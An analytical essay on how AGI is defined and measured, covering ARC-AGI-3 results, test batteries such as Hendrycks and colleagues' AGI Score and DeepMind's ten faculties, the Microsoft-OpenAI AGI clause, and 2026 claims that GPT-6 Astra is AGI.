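In 2025, people were far ahead of AI models at working out unfamiliar rules. PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding* describes a test in which 517 people outperformed Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 129 tasks in small grid worlds. In March 2026, the best models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments without instructions. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

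ARC-AGI-3 has unusually good human data. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 adults from the general population at a centre in San Francisco. Participants had one attempt at each environment they saw. They received the same information as the models and earned five dollars for each environment they solved.

ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the environments, which means that at least two participants solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. On the 25 public environments, participants made 342 attempts and succeeded in 145, or 42%. A machine that completed 60% of the environments would fall well short of the 100% figure but do better than most participants, so calling it subhuman would be Buckner's error.

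ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a model with people more precisely, by counting actions. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it needed about half as many. This is a demanding standard because it excludes people who gave up or got stuck. Astra achieved these results through an interface that preserved its reasoning between moves, and it scored much lower through the standard one. The standard interface is good for comparing models under identical conditions, but the first seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who keep their train of thought between moves.

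The choice of environments still favours people a little. ARC Prize removed or revised any environment that proved too hard for its human testers, but had no corresponding check for environments that only a machine could solve.

A model that matches people's scores may still work differently from them. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models take ten psychology experiments through the same kind of screen that human participants use. Models could finish an experiment without reproducing the patterns in people's responses. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a study that asked people and models to solve visual puzzles and state the rule behind each answer. Some of the models' correct answers came with rules that relied on accidental features of the puzzle.

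### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think we should expect this. They distinguish "familiar intelligence", which resembles our own in what it does or how it does it, from "strange intelligence", which combines strengths and weaknesses in ways we are not used to. An octopus is stranger to us than a dog, and AI is the strangest of all, because it shares neither our evolutionary history nor our bodily needs.

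They argue against what they call the linear model, which places all minds on one scale, with narrow AI below people, AGI level with them and superintelligence above. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to divide them up or decide how much each should count, so two equally reasonable schemes might give the same system very different scores. They conclude that nothing in the world corresponds to a single scale.

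A change to a picture that no person would notice can make an image-recognition program confuse a strawberry with a poodle. Critics take such mistakes as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel answer that people fall for optical illusions, which might look equally ridiculous to a creature immune to them. An isolated mistake does not refute a claim of general intelligence. Nor is a high IQ score enough to show that a machine has general intelligence, because the link between IQ and other abilities was found in people and may not hold for machines.

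This holds for isolated failures, but it is a weaker defence of a system that fails often. A machine that failed whenever its surroundings changed would lack generality by Chilson and Schwitzgebel's own definition, however alien its way of thinking.

### Ranking with and without weights

Three imaginary systems show how far the argument against a single scale goes. Each has scores for three abilities.

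| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.865 |

A is better than B at everything, so it ranks higher whatever the weights, and we can order the two without a theory of intelligence. A also ranks above C under equal weights but below it under the second set, and the scores alone do not determine which weights to use. Only some pairs of minds therefore have a definite order, which makes this what mathematicians call a partial order.

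The number of pairs of minds with a definite order depends on how many abilities we count. If each of two minds were equally likely to be ahead on each ability, independently of the others, the chance that one of them was ahead on all three would be one in four. With 16 abilities it would be one in 32,768. Real abilities are not independent, so one mind is ahead of another on every ability more often than this. In Herrmann's data, chimpanzees scored higher than orangutans on 14 of the 16 tasks and trailed by only 0.02 on each of the other two. They were ahead on all six of the broader scales into which the study grouped the tasks. Whether chimpanzees score higher than orangutans under every possible weighting therefore depends on how finely we divide the abilities.

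The choice of weights may have little practical effect on a ranking, even if it could change the ranking in principle. On ARC Prize's three benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, 90.4% and 30.16%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 96.5%, 83.9% and 72.44%. Neither model is ahead on all three, but if the first two benchmarks count equally, Opus 5 comes out ahead only when the third counts for less than about 8% of the total. Few people would choose such weights, so it is reasonable to say that Sonnet 5.5 did better overall. The order of A and C depends more on the weights. If abilities 2 and 3 count equally, A ranks higher only when ability 1 has more than about 23% of the weight, and sensible people could disagree about whether it should.

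Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no single scale ranks all minds, but a scale can still be useful for a limited group. They accept that a single number loses less information when abilities are strongly correlated, as they are among language models. It is much less informative for comparing a language model with a raven. A purpose can also determine how much weight each ability gets, as it does for a company that wants to automate office work.

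### "Human-level" as a standard

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that the standard of "human-level intelligence" shifts as machines improve, is vague about how to weigh strengths against weaknesses, and has no clear justification. They point out that apes presumably have general intelligence too, and ask why apes are not the standard.

A further difficulty is that "human" can refer to very different people in these experiments. Herrmann tested toddlers, and by their standard a typical chimpanzee is well above human level at using a stick. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize first compared machines with the second-best person on each level and later switched to the median player, which made the human standard easier to reach.

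There are still good reasons to compare machines with people. Humans are the best-known example of general intelligence, and ARC Prize calls them "our only proof point". A machine's failure at a task is more informative if ordinary people can do the task, because then we know it is possible. People also now do most of the work that anyone wants from AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that Goertzel thinks researchers concentrate on the human level because it gives them a concrete target, even though he does not regard AGI as tied to human characteristics.

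These are reasons for using people as a reference point, so this is not objectionably anthropocentric. They do not justify requiring the human pattern of abilities. Humans are the clearest example of general intelligence, but that does not make them its only possible form, just as a blackbird can be a perfect example of a bird even though birds do not have to sing.

"Human-level" is most useful when the speaker specifies the people, tasks and conditions. "Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful adult on 96% of the levels" is a clear claim that anyone with the data can check. "Astra has human-level intelligence" also covers abilities that ARC-AGI-3 does not test. If a machine were at least as good as an ordinary adult at everything on anybody's list, the second claim would hold however the abilities were weighted. If it were far ahead in mathematics but behind at learning a job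 over several months, its relation to a person would be roughly that of C to A, and two people could agree on every score but disagree about whether it had reached human level.

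## Test batteries that score or grade AGI

Test-battery designers try to compare the overall intelligence of machines and people by testing many abilities separately and reporting the results together. Some also decide what result would count as AGI.

### A percentage score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. It derives ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities and makes each worth 10% of an "AGI Score". A score of 100% signifies AGI.

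Each ability has separately scored parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of induction (4%), deduction (2%), understanding other people's thoughts (2%), planning (1%) and adaptation (1%), which means inferring a hidden sorting rule from feedback on earlier guesses. Long-term memory storage includes remembering the gist of a story or the exact order of a short sequence after a delay.

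The battery consists of task descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions. Graders can use the best questions available at the time and reword them in case a developer has trained a model on the published ones. This makes cheating harder, but two graders may give the same system different scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

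| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

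These scores are now out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models, and in November 2026 *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on the original figures. Newer models are clearly stronger. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5.

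Index points do not convert into percentages of AGI, but some of GPT-5's scores are surely too low for its successors. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, but GPT-6 Astra has worked out the hidden rules of nearly every environment in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5's zero for long-term storage is harder to update, because the score depends on what counts as a model's own memory.

### Who would get full marks

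Most well-educated adults would probably not score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a full score represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered everything tested.

The scores also depend on having the usual senses. A blind person could score at most 86%, losing 10% for visual processing and 4% for visual working memory. Blind people have general intelligence as clearly as anyone does, so a score of 100% cannot be necessary for it. If those marks should be excused because they reflect missing eyesight and not thinking, then the same allowance is due to GPT-4, which lost 26 points because it could neither see nor hear (20 for visual and auditory processing, and six for visual and auditory working memory). Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement for a similar reason, because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors.

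Psychologists validated the original tests on people, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this validation cannot show whether the adapted versions measure the same property in machines. A person who repeats a list of digits has to hold them in mind, while a language model still has the list in its input. Both GPT models got full marks for working memory with text, but those marks may mean less than they would for a person.

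### What equal weights hide

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but the skills within those abilities carry unequal weights. Speech recognition is worth 4% of the total score and planning 1%, so a system that transcribes speech perfectly but cannot plan scores higher than an otherwise identical system that can plan but cannot transcribe.

The weights also depend on how one divides the abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* takes a list of 16 broad abilities from the psychologist Kevin McGrew. The list includes smell, touch and several kinds of bodily skill, all of which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. It also has a single entry for long-term storage and retrieval, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as two abilities. If they had averaged these two and given the resulting nine abilities equal weight, the same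 answers would have earned GPT-5 a score of 61% instead of 57%.

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. But GPT-5's score could be anything from 0%, if only storage counted, to 100%, if only mathematics did. Nobody would propose either extreme, but because the score depends on the weights, 57% doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI.

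Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say other weights could be reasonable, and that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on storage would suffer from "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing the ability profile alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. This comparison fits badly with a score that adds the parts together, since GPT-5 scored zero on its weakest part.

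### Real abilities and workarounds

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for using a strength in one area to cover for a serious weakness in another. Their main example involves the context window, the text a model can take in at once. A programmer can put an entire codebase into it at the start of every session, so the model seems to remember the project. They object that this uses a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. Another example is a model that searches for facts it cannot reliably recall. The search hides both the poor recall and the lack of any memory that changes with experience.

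It is hard to say in general what makes something a contortion. Models such as GPT-5 use their skill with text to support their reasoning when they write out intermediate steps before answering difficult questions, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not list this as a contortion. Heavy computation cannot be the test, because a memory that requires it might still be perfectly reliable. Being an addition to the model cannot be the test either, since they suggest that a genuine memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters.

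Reynolds proposes an experiment to tell the two apart. Testers measure a system's performance with all its aids, then with damaged or limited aids, then with none. In one of his imaginary examples, the score falls from 80% to 45% to 20%, which shows that the aids were standing in for an ability the system lacked. In another, it falls from 80% to 70% to 65%, which shows that the aids were extending an ability the system had. As a rough guide, he treats losses of under 20 points at each step as a sign of a real ability. He treats a loss of more than 30 points at the first step, or a near-total collapse at the second, as a sign of a contortion.

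The experiment measures how much a system depends on its database, which is useful to know if the database might fail, but it does not always reveal a missing ability. Most adults can multiply two six-digit numbers with pencil and paper, but hardly anyone can do it in their head. Reynolds's test would count written multiplication as a contortion. It seems better to say that people can multiply on paper but not in their heads, and to specify which of the two each test measures.

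### Reynolds's weights

Reynolds's larger complaint is that Hendrycks and colleagues treat intelligence as a checklist. If intelligence is instead a homeostatic property cluster, a set of abilities held together by mechanisms, then a battery should give more weight to the abilities that matter most to the cluster and should check whether the cluster lasts.

An ability might be central because others depend on it, because damage to it impairs others, or because improving it makes the whole system more stable. Identifying the central abilities would require experiments that weaken or strengthen one ability at a time. Until those experiments are done, Reynolds would base 60% to 90% of the weighting on how closely each ability is related to the general factor in people, and the rest on a judgement about which abilities depend on which.

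His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for long-term storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed. Compared with equal weights, they raise the score of his sample profile only slightly, from 69.5 to 71.3, but raise GPT-5's from 57% to about 64%.

That rise is odd, because Reynolds's first example of what is wrong with equal weights is a system that cannot store new memories. A system that is perfect except for having no long-term storage scores 90 with equal weights and 93 with his. His weights deduct 7 points for the missing storage, compared with 6 for having no speed and 8 for being deaf. He doesn't correct this in later sections, and even writes that his weights give more credit for storage than for hearing, although the illustrative weights do the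 opposite.

One reason is that he too divides long-term memory in two, and the halves have a combined weight of 14%, the same as reasoning. A deeper reason is that correlations with the general factor describe differences among people, and nearly all people can form new memories. We can therefore learn very little from them about a mind that cannot form any.

### Reynolds's measures of stability

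Reynolds's other proposal deals with the amnesia much better. He objects that testing a system once cannot show whether its abilities last, and suggests three indices, each ranging from 0 to 1.

The index of profile stability compares a system's ten scores before and after a change in conditions, such as a delay, a reworded test or the loss of some aids. It is the correlation r between the two sets of scores, rescaled as (1 + r)/2. If every score halves, the correlation is still perfect, so Reynolds reports the average fall separately. The rescaling is misleading, because a profile unrelated to the earlier one has a correlation of 0 and still gets 0.5. The index is also undefined for a system with full marks for everything, such as the ideal AGI, because a correlation cannot be calculated when the scores do not vary.

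For the index of durable learning, testers teach the system new material, test it at once, and test it again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. If it scores 80% at first and then 60%, 40% and 40%, the later scores are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5 of the first, and the index is their average, 0.58. The formula doesn't subtract earlier knowledge, so a system that scored 60% before the lesson and 60% on every test afterwards would get a perfect 1 without having learned anything. Testers could fix this by counting only the gain from the lesson.

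The index of error correction gives a system several attempts at a hard task, typically five, with brief feedback after each. Suppose its error rates are 80%, 50%, 60%, 30% and 20%. The error rate fell by three-quarters overall, and seven-eighths of its total movement was downward, so the index is 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.66.

Reynolds combines the three indices by multiplying them and taking the cube root. Values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.55, whereas their average is 0.67. He replaces a value of zero with a millionth, so a system that is perfect on the other two indices but retains nothing gets 0.01. His highest category, for general-purpose systems, provisionally requires a weighted score above 90% and a combined stability above 0.9. The system without long-term storage meets the first requirement with 93% but falls far short of the second. In his account, the stability index, not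 the weights, makes amnesia a serious failure.

This makes lasting learning almost a necessary condition, although Reynolds says that membership of the cluster comes in degrees and that one mechanism can partly substitute for another. A person with severe amnesia who talks and reasons well would also score close to zero. Reynolds also wants his categories to trigger government oversight, and even the lowest, which brings extra monitoring, requires a stability above 0.75. A brilliant system that forgot everything overnight would escape that monitoring, although it could do a lot of damage before it forgot.

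Reynolds may also be wrong about what a delay reveals. He imagines a model whose reasoning score falls from 70% to 30% in a day, but a language model with fixed parameters does not change overnight. He predicts that after three days, models with poor durable learning will do much worse on new reasoning problems than models with good durable learning. This is probably false for models with fixed parameters, and Reynolds accepts that a failed prediction would count against his account. He offers no measurements of real models, so for now the indices are a proposal with made-up examples.

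### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI", an older scheme from Google DeepMind, gives a system a grade instead of a percentage. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) classified systems by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
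| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system has to reach the required standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. It does not need a body, and it does not need to be deployed, because Morris and colleagues define the levels by what a system could do. Their 2023 gradings are out of date, but the scheme is still useful for sorting definitions. They place Blaise Agüera y Arcas's view that language models were already AGI at level 1, Shane Legg's idea of a machine that can do what people typically can at level 2, and OpenAI's definition based on economically valuable work at level 4.

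The two columns for generality are cruder than the levels of performance. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) suggested dividing generality into five levels too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they objected to treating every system as either narrow or general, and based their levels on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered.

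"Skilled adults" is also more demanding than it sounds, because the comparison group changes with the task. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in it. On the same principle, they would compare its chemistry with that of people who know chemistry, and its translations with those of people who speak both languages. If the tasks include many specialised skills, nobody reaches the median on most of them, so a "Competent AGI" would be far more versatile than any person.

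Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark, so it is undecided whether the tasks include such skills. They expected a system would have to pass a very high percentage of the tasks, though probably not all, and declined to name a figure.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later DeepMind team that again included Morris and Legg divides cognition into ten faculties (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem-solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones.

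Burnell and colleagues want to test each faculty with several kinds of task, using questions that developers have not seen, and to have outsiders audit the results. A representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school should then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. That level of schooling is a lower and clearer standard than "well-educated". For each faculty, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score and so no need to weight the faculties.

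The two batteries would treat some systems differently. Burnell and colleagues test a whole system with its built-in tools, partly because developers often do not reveal how the parts fit together. A model that keeps notes in a built-in store could do well on their memory tests, while Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the notes a contortion. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a history test measures searching rather than memory if the system can search the internet, so they say the people in the sample should at least have the same tools. They also leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware. The AGI Score includes speed, so faster chips could raise a model's score without changing its profile on the DeepMind battery.

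Good tests did not yet exist for half of the faculties. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is an account by a member of the team that won the prize for executive functions.

Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark. They say that even a hypothetical system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions. But they come close to stating a necessary condition when they write that lagging behind humans on even one faculty would show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

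This condition depends on what "lagging behind humans" means. Suppose that scores on the ten faculties follow bell curves and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, about the same as for ordinary mental tests. Each score then behaves like a random quantity of its own minus one that all ten share. A person is above the median on everything only if the shared quantity is the smallest of the 11, which is true of one person in 11. Only about one in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile on everything. If lagging meant falling below the median, ten people out of 11 would lack the generality of human intelligence. Ordinary people are the standard example of general intelligence, so a much lower bar, such as a level that nearly all adults reach, would fit better.

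### Choices left to the designers

Psychologists developed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory without machines in mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that adapting the tests, weighting them and certifying a system as AGI are separate, later choices.

| | Abilities | Tests | Weights | Comparison group | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten, adapted from human psychology | Task descriptions; graders choose the questions | 10% each | A well-educated adult | 100% |
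| Reynolds | The same ten | Repeated over days and with fewer aids | 6% to 14%, as an illustration | The same, with human memory as a guide | Over 90%, with stability over 0.9, as an illustration |
| Morris and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks; no list | None proposed | None | Adults skilled at each task | Percentiles set; share of tasks left open |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties | Unseen questions; many tests still to build in early 2026 | None between faculties; left open within them | Adults with upper secondary education | None |

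Evidence can improve some of these choices. Researchers can find out how people score, whether a test predicts success at real work, and whether damage to one ability weakens others. The pass mark is different, because the same results can pass under one rule and fail under another. Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, has also proposed ten varied tasks with Miles Brundage. According to the AGI Society, they would regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Under a similar rule for abilities, the system that is perfect apart from long-term storage would pass with nine out of ten. It would fail Hendrycks and colleagues' requirement of 100% and Reynolds's requirement of stability. Under Levels of AGI, the verdict would depend on how many of the tasks needed a lasting memory and on the share of tasks required, which Morris and colleagues left open.

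## AGI in contracts and public claims

For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The two companies therefore could not leave the threshold for AGI open, as the designers of a test battery can when they publish a profile of scores without a pass mark. The companies ended this arrangement in April 2026. A few months later, OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia each suggested in public that AGI had arrived.

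### OpenAI's definitions

OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that this definition does not require a system to be conscious, have emotions or think as people do.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on how one measures "most". Suppose the tasks at which a system beats people take up 60% of all working hours but earn only 40% of all wages. The system is AGI if we count hours but not if we count wages. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable also depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If we count wages, a rise in nurses' pay could stop a system from being AGI even though the system had not changed. That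 would be odd in a definition of intelligence, but less odd in one meant to mark when AI transforms the economy.

In *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI also defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A brilliant AI adviser that needed constant supervision might meet this definition but not the charter's. Johnson asks which humans OpenAI has in mind, what the systems must be smarter at, and which tools they may use.

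### The Microsoft agreements

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through the companies' later statements. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

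In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a more exact condition from documents about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Willison asks whether AGI now simply meant the ability to earn that much. The wording does not go that far, because "only when" makes the profit necessary but not sufficient. The Decoder, summarising the same report, treats the profit as an additional requirement, alongside outperforming people at most commercially valuable work. On that reading, a narrow program that earned $100 billion by designing drugs would still not be AGI.

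The $100 billion figure came from what OpenAI had promised its investors, so it doesn't measure intelligence. If OpenAI had promised them half as much, the threshold for the same technology would have been half as high. But the condition made sense as protection for Microsoft, since OpenAI could not end Microsoft's rights until it had a system that could earn enough to pay the investors. Someone would still have had to estimate what a system could earn, because the condition referred to the ability to generate profits, not to profits already made.

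Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure for declaring AGI on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration, but did not name the panel's members or give their criteria. Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, notes that the panel's decision would trigger major changes in how the companies shared technology and revenue. OpenAI still controlled the timing, because the panel could verify a declaration only after OpenAI had made one.

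The two companies had opposite interests in the panel's verdict. OpenAI was paying Microsoft a share of its revenue and could stop once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would then lose that income, although its stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, gave it a reason to want OpenAI to succeed. An outside panel was a reasonable answer to this conflict, but it would still have needed a definition of AGI. In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition had not changed, but did not state it.

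On 27 April 2026 the companies replaced most of these terms with fixed dates, as OpenAI (2026) announced.

| | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | None; the licence is non-exclusive |
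| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The April announcement does not mention AGI. It describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison inferred from this that the AGI clause no longer applied. Quartz (2026) reported that Microsoft no longer had to assess whether OpenAI had achieved AGI before working out its obligations. Brockman confirmed in September that the term was no longer a contractual trigger.

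Using a date means that nobody has to agree about intelligence, much as voting laws set a minimum age instead of testing each citizen's maturity. But the change is only weak evidence that AGI cannot be defined, because OpenAI's stated reasons were simplicity and predictability, and a company may not want its payments to depend on an uncertain future event even if everyone would recognise it.

### What Brockman and Huang said

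OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and ended by saying "Welcome to the AGI era," but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) makes Brockman's claim sound more definite than it was. He told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would probably "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is partly a prediction about how people will use the term,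 and it could come true whichever definition is best.

Brockman gave no definition. He told Stratechery that AGI had turned out to be a "blurry thing", although OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. His nearest thing to a criterion was whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He regards it as a detail whether the system stores what it learns in its parameters or in a scratchpad. Hendrycks and colleagues, who want a memory that changes with experience, would probably call the scratchpad a contortion. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

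Others at OpenAI were more cautious. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company's official account did not call Astra AGI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while also saying it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

Jensen Huang was much more direct, but he did not define AGI either. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reproduces his post of 6 September, in which he wrote that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, that "AGI has arrived", and that another 400,000 chips are coming.

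Huang had made a similar claim in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) writes that Huang defined AGI there as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. But Fortune (2026), reporting a week after the podcast, attributes this measure to Fridman, who asked whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to that size. Huang did not mention the measure in September. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but called this "a hypothetical" until somebody saw it happen.

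Both men had a commercial interest in the claim. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106% from a year earlier, and Huang's post also advertised its chips. OpenAI was worth more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. These interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they do not show that the claim is false.

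### Why ARC-AGI-3 gave two scores

Some of the most striking evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore each unfamiliar game, work out how it behaves, identify a goal and plan how to reach it. The games are meant to require only very basic knowledge, so that a model cannot succeed by recalling facts.

According to Semafor, François Chollet said in March 2026, when the best models still scored below 1%, that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. Six months later Astra scored 99.9%. Because Chollet said this before he knew the result, his interpretation is better evidence of progress than one made afterwards.

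ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to a test. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes down between requests. The second harness, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses the record of a long game so that the model can continue from it. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

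The difference seems to come mainly from what Astra lost between moves. With the standard harness, it had to reconstruct its earlier thinking from notes, which apparently took a lot of work and still left it with too little information. ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before it acted. Its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but with the adapter it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even "none". The best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 with the standard harness, and the adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved both ways.

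吴 accepts both scores as genuine, but says that 62.7% is closer to the ability of the model alone, while 99.9% measures a complete, specially optimised system. This is only partly right, because although the adapter contributes by compressing long records, the hidden reasoning that the standard harness discards comes from the model itself. OpenAI also says that its settings were meant to match real use, not designed for ARC-AGI-3.

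ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 through the standard harness, which would make the lower score of 62.7% a reason to deny that Astra was AGI. But the human players never had to work from notes alone, so their results do not show whether ordinary people could meet this requirement.

Even a perfect score through either harness would not prove that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and had warned at the benchmark's launch that a full score would not be proof. Its definition of AGI, which follows Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning, requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games cover few of those skills. They have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness, whereas a new employee may have to work out what an unclear request means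 and whether it is still worth doing a week later.

### Astra's other results

Astra's scores on other tests vary widely. The table shows some of these scores from the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, alongside those of OpenAI's previous model and the best rival the page gives a score for.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best listed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (advanced mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
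| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam (complex professional tasks) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (difficult academic questions) | 57.2% | not listed | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

吴 takes the pattern to mean that Astra matches or exceeds people when the rules are clear and the answers are easy to check, but often fails at long tasks with vague goals. This interpretation fits the contrast between mathematics and office work, but it does not explain the score on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions have definite answers.

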